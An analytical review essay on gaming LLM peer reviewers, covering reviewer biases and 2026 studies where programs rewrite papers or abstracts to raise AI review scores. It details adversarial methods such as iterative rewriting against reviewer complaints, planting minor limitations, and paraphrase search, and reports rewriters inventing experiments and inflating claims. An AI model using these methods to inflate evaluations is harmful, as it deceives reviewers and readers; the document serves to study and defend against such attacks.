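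They then added the paper back in stages. A separate model, trained on real conference reviews, converted review text into a rating from 1 to 10.

| Text supplied | LLM Review | AI Scientist's reviewer | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

The systems gave nearly the same average rating when they saw only the title, abstract and introduction as when they saw the whole paper. Three open models behaved similarly, and one of them, Llama 3.1, rated the introduction higher than the full paper. The systems may still have made good use of the methods and results, since the average would barely change if reading those sections raised the ratings of good papers and lowered those of bad ones by similar amounts. But these averages give authors good reason to prioritize the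 introduction when time is short.

These models are from 2024, and later ones are much better at most tasks. But in Heilig's tests with fiction, models up to GPT-5.4 rated ornate nonsense above plain sentences. This suggests that some newer models, though they understand far more than e-rater did, still have the weakness Perelman exploited and give higher marks to prose that sounds sophisticated but means little.

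### Length and order

To measure a bias, researchers change only one feature of a text and compare the change in score with that of an unedited control. Many published results don't come from this design. For example, Ye and colleagues sorted 1,000 papers into six groups by length and found that longer papers were more likely to get a positive rating, most clearly with two of the three systems. Longer papers may also contain more experiments, so this result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Separating them would require padding each paper with text that adds no information.

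In *LLM-REVal*, the simulated conference from 2025, LLM-written papers scored higher than human ones even though they were shorter overall and had shorter sentences and paragraphs. The graders may still have favored length, since other features could have outweighed it, but the result does mean that an author can't count on padding to raise a manuscript's score. Even honest padding, which fills the available space with accurate but unnecessary experiments and explanations, gives the reader more work.

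A judge that compares two texts may favour the one it sees first, or the one it sees last. Presenting every pair in both orders separates this bias from differences in quality, which cancel out. If the judge then picks the first text in 60% of comparisons, the ten percentage points above 50% come from position, and at least a fifth of the pairs must have changed winner when the order changed. Authors can rarely use this bias, because they don't choose which paper the judge sees first, and most LLM reviewers of manuscripts score one paper at a time.

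### Names, citations and confidence

To measure the effect of prestige on ratings of the same research, Ye and colleagues had LLM Review rate 500 papers with their original details and with the authors' affiliations or names replaced by famous ones. The share rated positively (6 or higher) was 36.8% with the original details. It rose to 40.8% with well-known universities, 41.6% with well-known companies and 41.2% with well-known researchers, an increase of 20 to 24 papers. These three results are not independent because they share one baseline, and a baseline that was low by chance would have made all three look like a preference for fame.

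Authors can't use this bias at a conference with anonymous submissions, but at a journal that shows reviewers the names, a junior researcher could benefit from bringing in a well-known co-author.

Anonymous reviewing hides authors' names, but authors still control their citations. A judge has an *authority bias* if it rates a claim higher when the claim cites a prestigious source. One can test for this by adding or swapping the reference while leaving the claim and its evidence unchanged. The experiment with authors' names doesn't measure this effect, because a famous source may affect a judge differently from a famous author. An honest author could respond to the bias by citing the best-known paper that supports a point when a more obscure one supports it better. Nothing in the manuscript would be false, but readers would get a worse guide to the literature.

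To test whether graders reward confident wording, researchers can remove the hedges from a text and leave its findings unchanged. *LLM-REVal* has related evidence from a different method. It counted words about bias, risk, attacks and limitations in abstracts. Scores fell for human papers as these words became more frequent, but rose for LLM papers. The study's explanation is that humans frame such topics negatively, LLMs frame them positively, and LLM reviewers give lower scores to negative framing.

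The problem with that explanation is that measured sentiment in the human abstracts increased with the number of critical words. If a higher value means a more positive tone, as it usually does, the papers with the most critical words were not the most negatively framed. The lower scores might come from the topics, or from some other difference between papers on fairness and papers on subjects like image generation. Comparing scores for the same abstract under two framings would show whether framing is the cause.

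If LLM reviewers do favour confidence, authors can respond by deleting hedges such as "may" and "in our setting". This would do more damage than padding, because readers use hedges to judge how far to trust a result. Removing them can make a paper less accurate even if every number in it is correct.

### Papers written by machines

Researchers can measure self-preference by having two models judge each other's work. Let model A write text *a* and model B write text *b*, and write *S*_A(*a*) for A's score of its own text. The quantity of interest is

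[*S*_A(*a*) − *S*_A(*b*)] − [*S*_B(*a*) − *S*_B(*b*)]

If *a* is one point better and both judges score it that way, each bracket contains that point and it cancels. Suppose A scores the texts 8 and 6, and B scores them 7 and 6. The result is 1, so A and B together favour their own texts by one point more than the difference in quality explains. A general bias toward LLM-written text over human text also cancels, so this calculation can't detect it. Detecting it requires human-written papers, and preferably human judges.

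*LLM-REVal* took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had a writing system built on two DeepSeek models produce a paper from the keywords of each. DeepSeek-R1 then acted as the reviewers and area chair. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested this reviewer on 100 other ICLR papers. It predicted the real decision 73.7% of the time, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.50. The test was easier than real reviewing because it left out papers with official scores above 4 and below 6.

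When compared with human papers on the same keywords, the LLM papers won 66% of the comparisons, lost 26% and tied the rest. In the simulation, 78% of the LLM papers were accepted, against 49% of the human papers. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. The acceptance threshold was 6, between the two averages, so a difference of 0.28 points was enough to change the outcome for many papers.

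None of the LLM papers reported a real experiment. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the writing system predicted the results and wrote them up. The 78% acceptance rate is therefore for papers with invented results, which the reviewer could not detect because it received only the text.

The LLM papers might still have been better pieces of writing. To check, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the LLM paper had the largest advantage, with average scores of 6.5 against 5.68, and asked people which paper was better. People chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the LLM paper 33.3%. These percentages would fit 30 judgements, with 17 for the human paper, 10 for the LLM paper and three undecided. If so, the evidence that people prefer the human papers is weak, since 27 coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 about a quarter of the time. The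 evidence that people don't share the LLM reviewer's preference is much stronger, because the reviewer scored the LLM paper higher in all 15 pairs. But the reviewer's largest errors are likely to be in the pairs with the widest gaps, so these results don't show how people would have judged the other 85.

The reviewer and the writer came from the same company, so self-preference in the narrow sense is a possible cause. It is probably not the only one, because GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same patterns as reviewers. *LLM-REVal* suggests that they all favour the style of LLM writing, which has shorter sentences, longer words and more varied vocabulary. Vocabulary was measured as the share of distinct words in a paper, which was 0.43 for LLM papers and 0.26 for human ones. This share falls as a text gets longer and repeats more words, so some of the difference may exist only because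 the LLM papers were shorter.

A better way to test the effect of style is to change the style and keep the content. The researchers had an LLM rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph, and scores rose as it rephrased more of the text. With 40% rephrased, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25 gain is about as large as the gap between human and LLM papers. Some of the gain may be deserved if the rephrasing made the papers easier to follow.

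This is the easiest of these biases to exploit unintentionally. Most conferences allow authors to polish their English with an LLM, and people writing in a second language have good reason to do so. If the reviewer is also an LLM, they get a higher score for work that is no better, which puts authors who write well without help at a disadvantage.

When rejected papers were revised and resubmitted, their scores rose by about a third of a point. For the LLM papers, the researchers also asked people whether the revisions had dealt with the reviewers' complaints. They set aside 56 complaints that rewording could not resolve. The revision improved on the original for 81 of the other 174 complaints, or 47%. The higher scores therefore reflected some real improvement, but the papers still had more than half of the problems that rewriting could have addressed.

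The second check looked at papers that were never accepted. All the LLM papers were accepted by the third round, while 5% of the human papers were still rejected after five revisions. *LLM-REVal* considers these papers undervalued, because the real ICLR reviewers had scored them around 5 out of 10 and one had been accepted. This is weak evidence, since a 5 is a middling score and most of these papers may well have deserved rejection.

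### Limitations that authors disclose

Many conferences encourage authors to state the limitations of their work. Ye and colleagues collected 500 papers with such statements and measured how much the reviews repeated them. One LLM's reviews overlapped with the stated limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did, and the other three models tested also repeated them more than people did. In one example, one paper's authors admitted that they had relied on a single benchmark, hadn't tested larger models and couldn't explain why their method worked. The LLM's review listed the same three weaknesses in different words.

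LLM graders' bias toward repeating the weaknesses that authors admit can hurt honest authors. The LLM turns a frank admission into a reason for rejection, and it has less to copy when an author discloses nothing. A human reviewer may see no point in repeating the admission, or may give the author credit for it.

Ye and colleagues are more worried about the exploit, which they call implicit manipulation. An author can choose to mention only minor limitations that are easy to fix. If the LLM repeats those, the author has an answer ready before the review arrives, and may even have run the missing experiment. A conference would find it hard to object, because every statement in the paper would be true and the conference itself asked authors to disclose limitations.

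The 4.5-fold difference establishes the bias, at least for those models, but not that authors can exploit it, because the papers were ordinary submissions and nobody had rewritten their limitations to influence a reviewer. For the exploit to work, the minor limitations would have to displace more serious criticisms, and the LLM might list both instead. Researchers could test this by giving the same reviewer two versions of each paper, one that discloses its serious limitations and one that discloses only trivial ones, then checking whether the serious criticisms disappear from the second review and whether the score goes up.

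## How far can rewriting a manuscript raise an LLM reviewer's score?

In 2026 several research groups measured how much rewriting alone can raise an LLM reviewer's score. Their experiments share a basic design in which an LLM reviews a manuscript, a program rewrites it without doing new research, and the LLM reviews the new version. Average gains ranged from almost nothing to a little over two points on a 10-point scale. The differences seem to depend mainly on how many attempts the program got, what feedback it received and how the researchers counted success.

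### One rewrite

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested rewriting that takes an author almost no effort. For each of 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, they gave a language model the paper's source file and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper once. They call this *paper laundering*, and it costs about $0.25 per paper. They ran 24 conditions, combining four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

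Across all 24 conditions, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every one. GPT-5.4 raised scores more than the other rewriter with all three reviewers. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits self-preference because both rewriters were GPT models.

Little in this design would inflate the gain. Baumann and colleagues didn't select papers for low scores, and they counted every rewrite whether or not it helped, so rescoring noise should average out to zero. The edits are a bigger problem because, although most were stylistic, some changed the substance, mainly by adding interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so part of the 0.45 gain may come from unsupported claims.

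### Ten rounds of small edits

*Review Arcade* used far more papers and included a control with no edits. Its 984 papers came from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences, where reviewers score papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. About a third of the papers had been rejected. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, both reviewed and edited the papers. In each of ten rounds, it reviewed the current version and proposed one edit, which a checking step could block. The next round started from the latest version even if the score had fallen.

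For the control, the researchers had the model score the unedited papers ten times.

| Setting | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell | Average change in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Default instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |

The control makes the 36% much less impressive. After ten rounds of cosmetic edits, 354 papers had a higher score, but 267 papers got a higher score without any edits. Compared with this control, the edits produced 87 more rises and 57 fewer falls, which is a real but small effect. It was larger for rejected papers (*d* = 0.32), whose authors have the most reason to revise, than for accepted ones (*d* = 0.13).

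*Review Arcade* based its default instructions on those of Baumann and colleagues but didn't find a significant effect. The *p*-value was 0.012, and the study required less than 0.001 because it ran many tests. This is weak evidence against the earlier result. *Review Arcade* removed the instructions that might lead to more than cosmetic changes, and its editor made one edit at a time, whereas Baumann and colleagues had the whole paper rewritten. It also used a different model as editor and reviewer. The gain from simply asking a model to improve a paper seems to depend heavily on such details.

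Permission to fabricate evidence helped less than the researchers expected. The editor mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, and it seldom invented results outright. The researchers suggest that the additions may have contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training may have held it back, but they tested neither explanation. The percentages for this setting fit a sample of 660 papers and can't come from 984, so the comparison with the other rows may not be exact.

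Fabricated results can still get a paper accepted. In *LLM-REVal*'s simulated conference, the reviewer accepted 78% of LLM-written papers, although all their results were invented. A model that writes a whole paper can keep its fabrications consistent, which is harder for an editor that changes one passage at a time.

### Revision guided by the reviewer's complaints

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* reports the largest average gain of the four main studies. It used more than 500 unpublished preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing, excluding papers that LLM reviewers scored very low or very high. The rewriting program could freely change the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the descriptions of methods and results without changing the facts, but it could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

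The program ran for up to eight rounds. In each round it read three reviews of the paper, listed the recurring complaints, chose from more than 20 kinds of edit and produced a new version. It then got three new reviews and kept the new version only if they were clearly more favourable than before. In the main experiment, the same model rewrote and reviewed the paper.

| Reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
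|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain over the three reviewers was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain. Having the winning version reviewed again would remove this inflation, but the study describes no fresh reviews for its main result. The reported gains therefore seem to come from the same reviews that selected the winning versions.

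Keeping the highest-scoring of eight versions would raise the score even if editing had no effect, because the reviewer's scores vary between runs. When the same model reviewed the same paper three times, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.28 for Sonnet 4, 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.10 for Sonnet 4.5. Averaging three reviews divides the standard deviation by √3, and the highest of eight draws is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Selection alone would therefore add about 0.23 points for Sonnet 4, 0.16 for GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5. The reported gains are 1.47, 0.91 and 1.24, so this noise explains only a small part of them.

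This estimate covers only how much scores vary when the text stays the same. The researchers had set the Claude reviewers to vary very little between runs, but a reviewer that scores the same text consistently can still change its score after a meaningless change of wording. By trying eight versions, the program could find wording that one model happens to score higher. The gain would recur if the same model reviewed the manuscript again, but not necessarily if another model did.

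We can also be less sure than the rules suggest that the edits preserved the content. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and rated five aspects from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). By the study's threshold, only 20 of the 30 pairs had the same content. Experimental set-up scored 1.93 and methods 1.87, but conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. The program seems to have left the experiments alone but often changed what the papers claimed to have shown. A reviewer that gives a higher score to a stronger claim on the same evidence makes a different mistake from one that rewards better wording.

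### Changing only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a typical paper's text. Their main results cover 80 rejected conference papers, 40 from ICLR 2025 and 40 AI-generated ones from Agents4Science, a conference that accepts such work. They also tested 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*. The reviewers were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini.

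They tried three strategies. The first reworded the abstract while keeping its exact meaning, the second wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the contribution. For each strategy, a program ran five rounds, usually with four candidates per round. It scored each candidate using six reviews and carried the best one forward. The process took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

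Writing a new abstract from a summary worked best with both reviewers, so exaggeration wasn't necessary. Li and colleagues raised the score significantly for about 38% of papers when they used the best of the three strategies for each paper. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Ratings for soundness and contribution also rose, although an abstract contains no experiments or proofs.

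These averages leave out the 62% of papers for which the rewriting failed. If those papers' scores didn't change on average, the gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.33 with GPT, close to what Baumann and colleagues found with one rewrite of the whole paper.

Li and colleagues also report that more than 60% of papers got a higher average score from at least one strategy, whether or not the rise was significant. This is very weak evidence of an effect, because if rewriting did nothing, the original and its three rewrites would be equally likely to score highest, and at least one rewrite would beat the original up to three times in four. The 38% with a significant rise is much stronger evidence, since three tests at a 5% threshold would produce a significant rise by chance for at most 15% of papers. The final evaluation also used eight reviews per paper, while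 the search used six, which suggests that the final reviews were new rather than reused from the search.

The success rate was above 50% for papers that the first AI review had recommended rejecting. Their authors have the most to gain, but the comparison probably overstates the method's effect a little, because some of these papers had been unlucky in their first reviews and would have scored higher the second time even without rewriting.

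*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) used a program that wrote eight paraphrases of a paper's abstract in each of 32 rounds, with access to the scores of earlier paraphrases. Each paraphrase was reviewed eight times, for a total of more than 2,000 reviews per paper. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The test used 128 papers for each of five conferences, all of which these reviewers had scored below half marks. With ICLR's review form, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model that wrote the paraphrases. Writing the same number of paraphrases without access to any scores raised the average to only 4.6.

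| Study | Papers | Reviewer models | Permitted edits | Control or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 from ICLR 2026, chosen at random | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One rewrite of the whole paper | 24 combinations of instructions, rewriter and reviewer | +0.45 on average (scale 1–10) |
| *Review Arcade* | 984 from ACL Rolling Review | Qwen3.6-35B | Ten rounds of cosmetic edits | Unedited papers scored again | 36% up and 22% down, against 27% and 28% without edits (scale 1–5) |
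| *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* | Over 500 preprints | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Up to eight rounds of presentation edits | Three other rewriting methods on some of the papers | +1.21 on average; 75.1% gained at least 1 point (scale 1–10) |
| Li and colleagues | 80 rejected and 20 published | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini | Abstract only, five rounds | Eight reviews before and after, with a significance test | About 38% succeeded, gaining 1.31 or 0.88 on average (10-point scale) |
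| Kaneko | 128 low-scoring papers for each of five conferences | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Abstract only, 32 rounds | Paraphrases written without seeing scores | 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4 on ICLR's form |

### Why the gains differ

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* provides the best evidence, because it tested several methods on the same papers with the same reviewers. With Sonnet 4 as reviewer, a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues raised scores by 0.33 points, and a shortened version of Kaneko's search raised them by 0.46. A program that revised the whole paper for eight rounds, but didn't choose its edits to fit the reviewer's complaints, raised them by 0.90. The paper's full system raised them by 1.53. With Sonnet 4.5, the methods ranked the same but the gains were smaller, at 0.25, 0.27, 0.55 and 1.02.

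Scores therefore seem to rise with more rounds, more of the paper open to editing, and closer attention to the reviewer's complaints. The researchers presumably tuned their own system more carefully than its rivals, and they gave Kaneko's method 24 candidates where the original used over 250, so the exact ratios are only a rough guide. The eight-round program with no adversarial aim still got more than half of the full gain, so an author who keeps revising in good faith until the AI review improves might get much of the benefit of gaming it.

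Experiments also differ in how much feedback the rewriting program receives. In Kaneko's experiment it received only scores, which were enough to raise the gain on the ICLR form from 0.4 points to between 1.0 and 2.2. A written review gives a program more information because it includes the reviewer's complaints.

The studies also differ in which version they kept. *Review Arcade* kept the latest version even when it scored lower, while the programs with larger gains discarded failed attempts. Authors would do the same, so the advantage is realistic, but it makes fresh reviews of the selected version essential.

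The size of a score gain depends partly on the rating scale. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* uses ICLR's form, which allows only the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Moving up one step from 3 adds two points, but moving up one step from 5 adds only one. Sonnet 4 started from an average of 3.80 and GPT-5-mini from 5.12, so the same change of opinion would produce a larger gain for Sonnet 4. GPT-5-mini's smaller gain may therefore overstate its resistance to gaming. High initial scores also leave less room for improvement. The GPT reviewers used by Baumann and colleagues gave papers an average of 7.3, while human reviewers gave 4.3.

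These studies also define success differently, so comparing their rates of 36%, 38% and 75.1% directly would be misleading. *Review Arcade* counts any rise in score, and more than a quarter of unedited papers had one. Li and colleagues require a statistically significant rise, and *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* requires a rise of a full point.

### What moves the score

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, polishing sentences worked less well than some other changes, which suggests that LLM reviewers don't simply reward good prose. The program kept the new version in 30.8% of all rounds. This rose to 49.3% in rounds that included rewriting the related-work section to set the paper apart from earlier research, and to 44.9% in rounds that included a longer discussion of the existing results. The rate was 27.8% for local polishing and 26.5% for adding boxes that set out the algorithm.

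The study concludes that changing how a reviewer understands a paper works better than improving its surface. The data support this only loosely, because the program chose its edits to fit each paper's reviews and often used several in one round, so we can't attribute a success to any one edit. The study also classes the removal of self-critical words as a surface edit, yet rounds with this edit succeeded more often (40.0%) than rounds that reframed the abstract (37.4%). Still, the other experiments are consistent with the study's conclusion. Li and colleagues gained more by writing a new abstract than by rewording the old one, and *Review Arcade*'s cosmetic edits had only a small effect.

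Rewriting increased praise more often than it softened criticism. Another model compared the reviews before and after each round. The strengths became more favourable in 86.1% of rounds, while the criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. Criticism may be harder to reduce because a paragraph defending a weakness also draws attention to it. Even among the rounds in which the overall score rose, the criticism became harsher in 15.8%.

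Sonnet 4.5 made these comparisons and was also one of the reviewers, so it may share their preferences. To check its judgment, the researchers gave it pairs of human reviews whose ratings, which were hidden, differed by at least three points. It correctly identified the more critical review in over 92% of pairs and the one more positive about strengths in at least 85%.

When a paper's main problem was missing evidence, such as tests on only one dataset, scores rose for the first few rounds of rewriting and then levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. The two Claude reviewers' averages after rewriting, 5.27 and 5.42, are in this range. On ICLR's form, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it, so better presentation typically moved a weak paper from a clear rejection to the borderline. The reviewers still marked it down for the missing experiments.

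### From 3 to 6 with the same two datasets

The score of the paper on embedding quality rose from 3 to 6, a better result than this limit would suggest. The first review, by Sonnet 4.5, listed six weaknesses. After the rewrite, three were gone and three remained in a milder form. Soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 on a four-point scale.

Some complaints remained, including the one about having only two datasets. In the review that praised the datasets as complementary, the LLM reviewer still called the experiments narrow in scope but no longer said that two datasets were too few for a leading conference.

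The reviewer had also objected at first that the theory wasn't rigorous. The program restated a known mathematical bound as a formal proposition, with no new result, and the reviewer then complained only that the theory lacked depth. The reviewer had also worried that the proposed measure agreed so closely with an existing one that it might add nothing, but dropped this objection after the program described the two measures as complementary in the discussion. In both cases the reviewer seems to have accepted a new description of the work as a substitute for improving it.

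I find one of the study's examples of manipulation less convincing than the rest. The first review complained that the paper had no analysis of computational cost, and the program added one to the discussion. If that analysis was correct, it resolved the complaint, and the reviewer was right to drop it.

The program also planted minor limitations in the discussion, and the two new weaknesses in the second review both matched them. This looks like the implicit manipulation that Ye and colleagues feared. But this is only one paper, and many edits were made together, so we can't tell whether the planted limitations displaced the original criticisms or merely appeared beside those that survived the other edits.

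### Other reviewers and newer models

An author usually doesn't know which model a conference will use, so the score gain on a different reviewer matters more than the gain on the reviewer used during rewriting. The gain on a different reviewer is also a cleaner measurement, because the author didn't use that reviewer's scores to choose the winning version.

Kaneko found that paraphrases optimised for one model also raised the scores other models gave, but by less. Averaged over the five conferences' scales, the original papers scored 2.7. The paraphrased papers scored between 4.2 and 4.5 when reviewed by the model they were optimised for, and between 3.2 and 3.8 when reviewed by a different one. Depending on the model, about a third to three-fifths of the gain remained.

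*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* reports a similar pattern on a subset of its papers, with an average gain of 1.42 points for matching models and 0.88 for different ones.

| Paper optimised for | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Every gain is positive, but they range from 0.13 to 1.93 across models. The two Claude models give each other's papers much larger gains than Sonnet 4.5 gives GPT-5-mini's. The subset was probably tiny, since all nine figures are multiples of one-fifteenth, which is what five papers with three reviews each would produce. The individual values are therefore unreliable.

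Optimising papers with ICLR's review form also raised their scores under the forms of two other large conferences, by 0.60 points for NeurIPS and 0.53 for ICML, both on six-point scales. Li and colleagues found that rewritten abstracts also raised scores with other models and with review instructions of different lengths. *Review Arcade* didn't test whether gains transfer.

A score gain that transfers to other LLM reviewers isn't just noise or a quirk of one model. It may still be deserved, because a paper that had become clearer would also score higher with every competent reviewer.

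The reviewers in these experiments range from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all of them trail the strongest models of late 2026, though Li and colleagues also tested abstracts optimised for Gemini 3 Flash on the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may be harder to game. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Sonnet 4.5's scores moved less than its predecessor's, by 1.24 points against 1.47, but two models are too few to show a trend. Stronger models are also better rewriters. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.4 raised scores more than GPT-5.1 did. A conference that adopts a newer reviewer has to expect authors to use newer rewriters too.

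### Rewritten papers become more alike

Baumann and colleagues also asked what would happen to scientific writing if many authors rewrote their manuscripts this way. They converted each paper's abstract and introduction into an embedding and measured how similar the papers were. The average similarity rose from 0.497 before rewriting to 0.529 after, an increase of 6.5%.

They report this for 6,903 pairs of papers, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs. It would take 118 papers to form 6,903. Either this analysis used a different sample or the description contains a mistake. The direction of the result is still plausible, since one model's habits would show in everything it rewrites.

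Baumann and colleagues interpret the convergence as a step towards an "intellectual monoculture", in which papers drift towards whatever the AI reviewer scores highly. But the research in the papers didn't change, so the measurement shows only that their descriptions of it became more similar. The AI reviewer may not be the cause, because a model asked to rewrite papers for human readers might make them equally similar. Comparing rewrites made with and without the AI review would separate the two explanations.

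The rewritten papers contained more words of emphasis, such as "robust" and "strong", but also more hedges, such as "may" and "typically". The added hedges are some evidence against the idea that authors please LLM reviewers by sounding certain. The rewriter was answering criticism, and adding a hedge is an easy way to respond to the complaint that a claim goes too far. The program in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, by contrast, often removed words that made the work sound preliminary. Both sets of papers scored higher, so raising a score doesn't seem to require either more hedging or less.

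### What an inflated review does to the decision

A higher AI score harms paper selection only if it affects somebody's decision. Li and colleagues report that inflated AI reviews could influence decision-makers, and that some editorial recommendations shifted from rejection towards acceptance.

The effect at a real conference depends on how much weight the AI review carries. If it is one of three reviews and the chair looks at the average, a gain of 1.21 points raises that average by 0.4. If the conference adds it to three human reviews, the average rises by 0.3. Either could decide a borderline case, but neither would rescue a paper that the human reviewers clearly rejected. If an editor uses only an AI review to decide which submissions go to human reviewers, the full 1.21 points would count toward that decision.

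Real acceptance decisions give some indication of how much influence AI-written reviews have had. Baumann and colleagues used labels from a detection tool to identify 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other review. Among these, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time when they used the scores from human reviews, and 71% of the time when they used the scores from AI-generated reviews.

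So the decisions followed the human reviews more closely. One possible reason is that only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so a paper's average human score usually drew on more reviews and was less noisy. Chairs need not have recognised the AI-generated reviews and discounted them. Still, 71% is well above the 50% expected if the AI-generated scores were unrelated to the decisions. Chairs may have relied on those scores, or the scores and decisions may both have reflected the same merits and faults in the papers. Finding out how far a chair would follow an inflated score would require an experiment that changes only the AI review.

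## How can gaming be told apart from real improvement?

A paper that scores higher after a rewrite may deserve its new score, because the rewrite may have made it clearer. A reviewer who can't follow a method can't give credit for it, and later readers would have had the same trouble. On this view, the rewriting programs improved the papers as a good editor would, and the LLM reviewers were right to reward the changes. The size of the gains doesn't refute this, because the experiments measured them with the same kind of reviewer whose judgement is in question.

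Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make a manuscript more readable and more correct. But laundering, as they define it, adds no experiments and has no human oversight, and the program changes the text to suit the AI reviewer. They add that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, so someone who submits an unchecked rewrite risks unintentional plagiarism or misconduct. Papers would also become more alike, even if each one became clearer.

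The points about responsibility and similarity are reasons to dislike laundering even if it improves papers, so they don't answer the objection. The program's aim doesn't settle it either, since a program that pursues a score can still produce a clearer paper. Baumann and colleagues argue elsewhere that nobody can show AI reviewers to be less biased than people, because no true measure of a paper's quality exists. That seems right, but without such a measure it is equally hard to show that laundered papers are no better.

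*Review Arcade* is more cautious. When its editor could make only cosmetic changes, it mostly clarified sentences and restructured passages. The study suggests that clarifying and copy-editing may do little for the core of a paper, which would point to gaming, while restructuring can change a paper substantially with little new content. It concludes that whether the edits count as gaming depends on how far we trust human reviewers to look past presentation. If human reviewers would also have raised their scores, the LLM responded as they would have.

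Neither study had people review both versions without knowing which was the original. *Review Arcade* calls human review of the edited papers the best experiment but "virtually impossible" after the edits. That may be true of the original reviewers, who have already read the paper, but researchers could recruit new ones.

### What people prefer when they see both versions

In blind comparisons for *APRES*, readers preferred the rewritten paper to the original in 287 of 364 pairs, or 79%. (The paper reports an interval of 70.1% to 79.0%, but that count would give roughly 74% to 83%.) This is better evidence of real improvement than the rise in the program's own rubric score, and it shows that an LLM can rewrite a paper in ways that people like.

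Readers' 79% preference for the revised papers doesn't show how much better the papers became. When two versions differ only in the edits, a single awkward paragraph in the original is reason enough to choose the revision. If every reader noticed that paragraph, the revision would win every comparison, though perhaps none of them would change their rating by half a point. A large gain in LLM scores could therefore be mostly deserved or mostly undeserved, even with a 79% preference. *APRES* was also meant to make papers easier for people to read, and a program designed only to raise an LLM reviewer's scores might do worse with human readers.

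People don't always prefer the text that an LLM prefers. In the blind comparison in *LLM-REVal*, 13 readers, seven of whom had reviewed papers before, chose human-written papers more often than LLM-written ones. They did so even though the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin.

*LLM-REVal* also checks more directly whether gains are deserved. After the LLM-written papers were revised, 117 complaints from the first AI reviews no longer appeared in the second. Two of the study's authors compared the relevant paragraphs and agreed that 81 of these problems had improved. The other 36 (31%) disappeared without an improvement that both authors could see. Some may have disappeared by chance, because an LLM doesn't list the same complaints every time. The authors also knew which version was the revision, which may have made them generous.

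### How well did LLM scores match human scores before anyone gamed them?

A rise in a score from an LLM judge is better evidence of real improvement if the judge's scores already tracked human judgement. Baumann and colleagues compared reviewers on their 60 ICLR papers, using the ratings that people gave before any discussion with the authors.

| Reviewers of the same paper | Correlation of scores |
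|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| Two humans | 0.14 |

With the two models pooled, AI and human scores correlated at 0.15, which Baumann and colleagues call weak. Across all ICLR 2026 papers, two human scores correlated at 0.18. On this evidence, an AI review predicts a human reviewer's score about as well as a second human review does.

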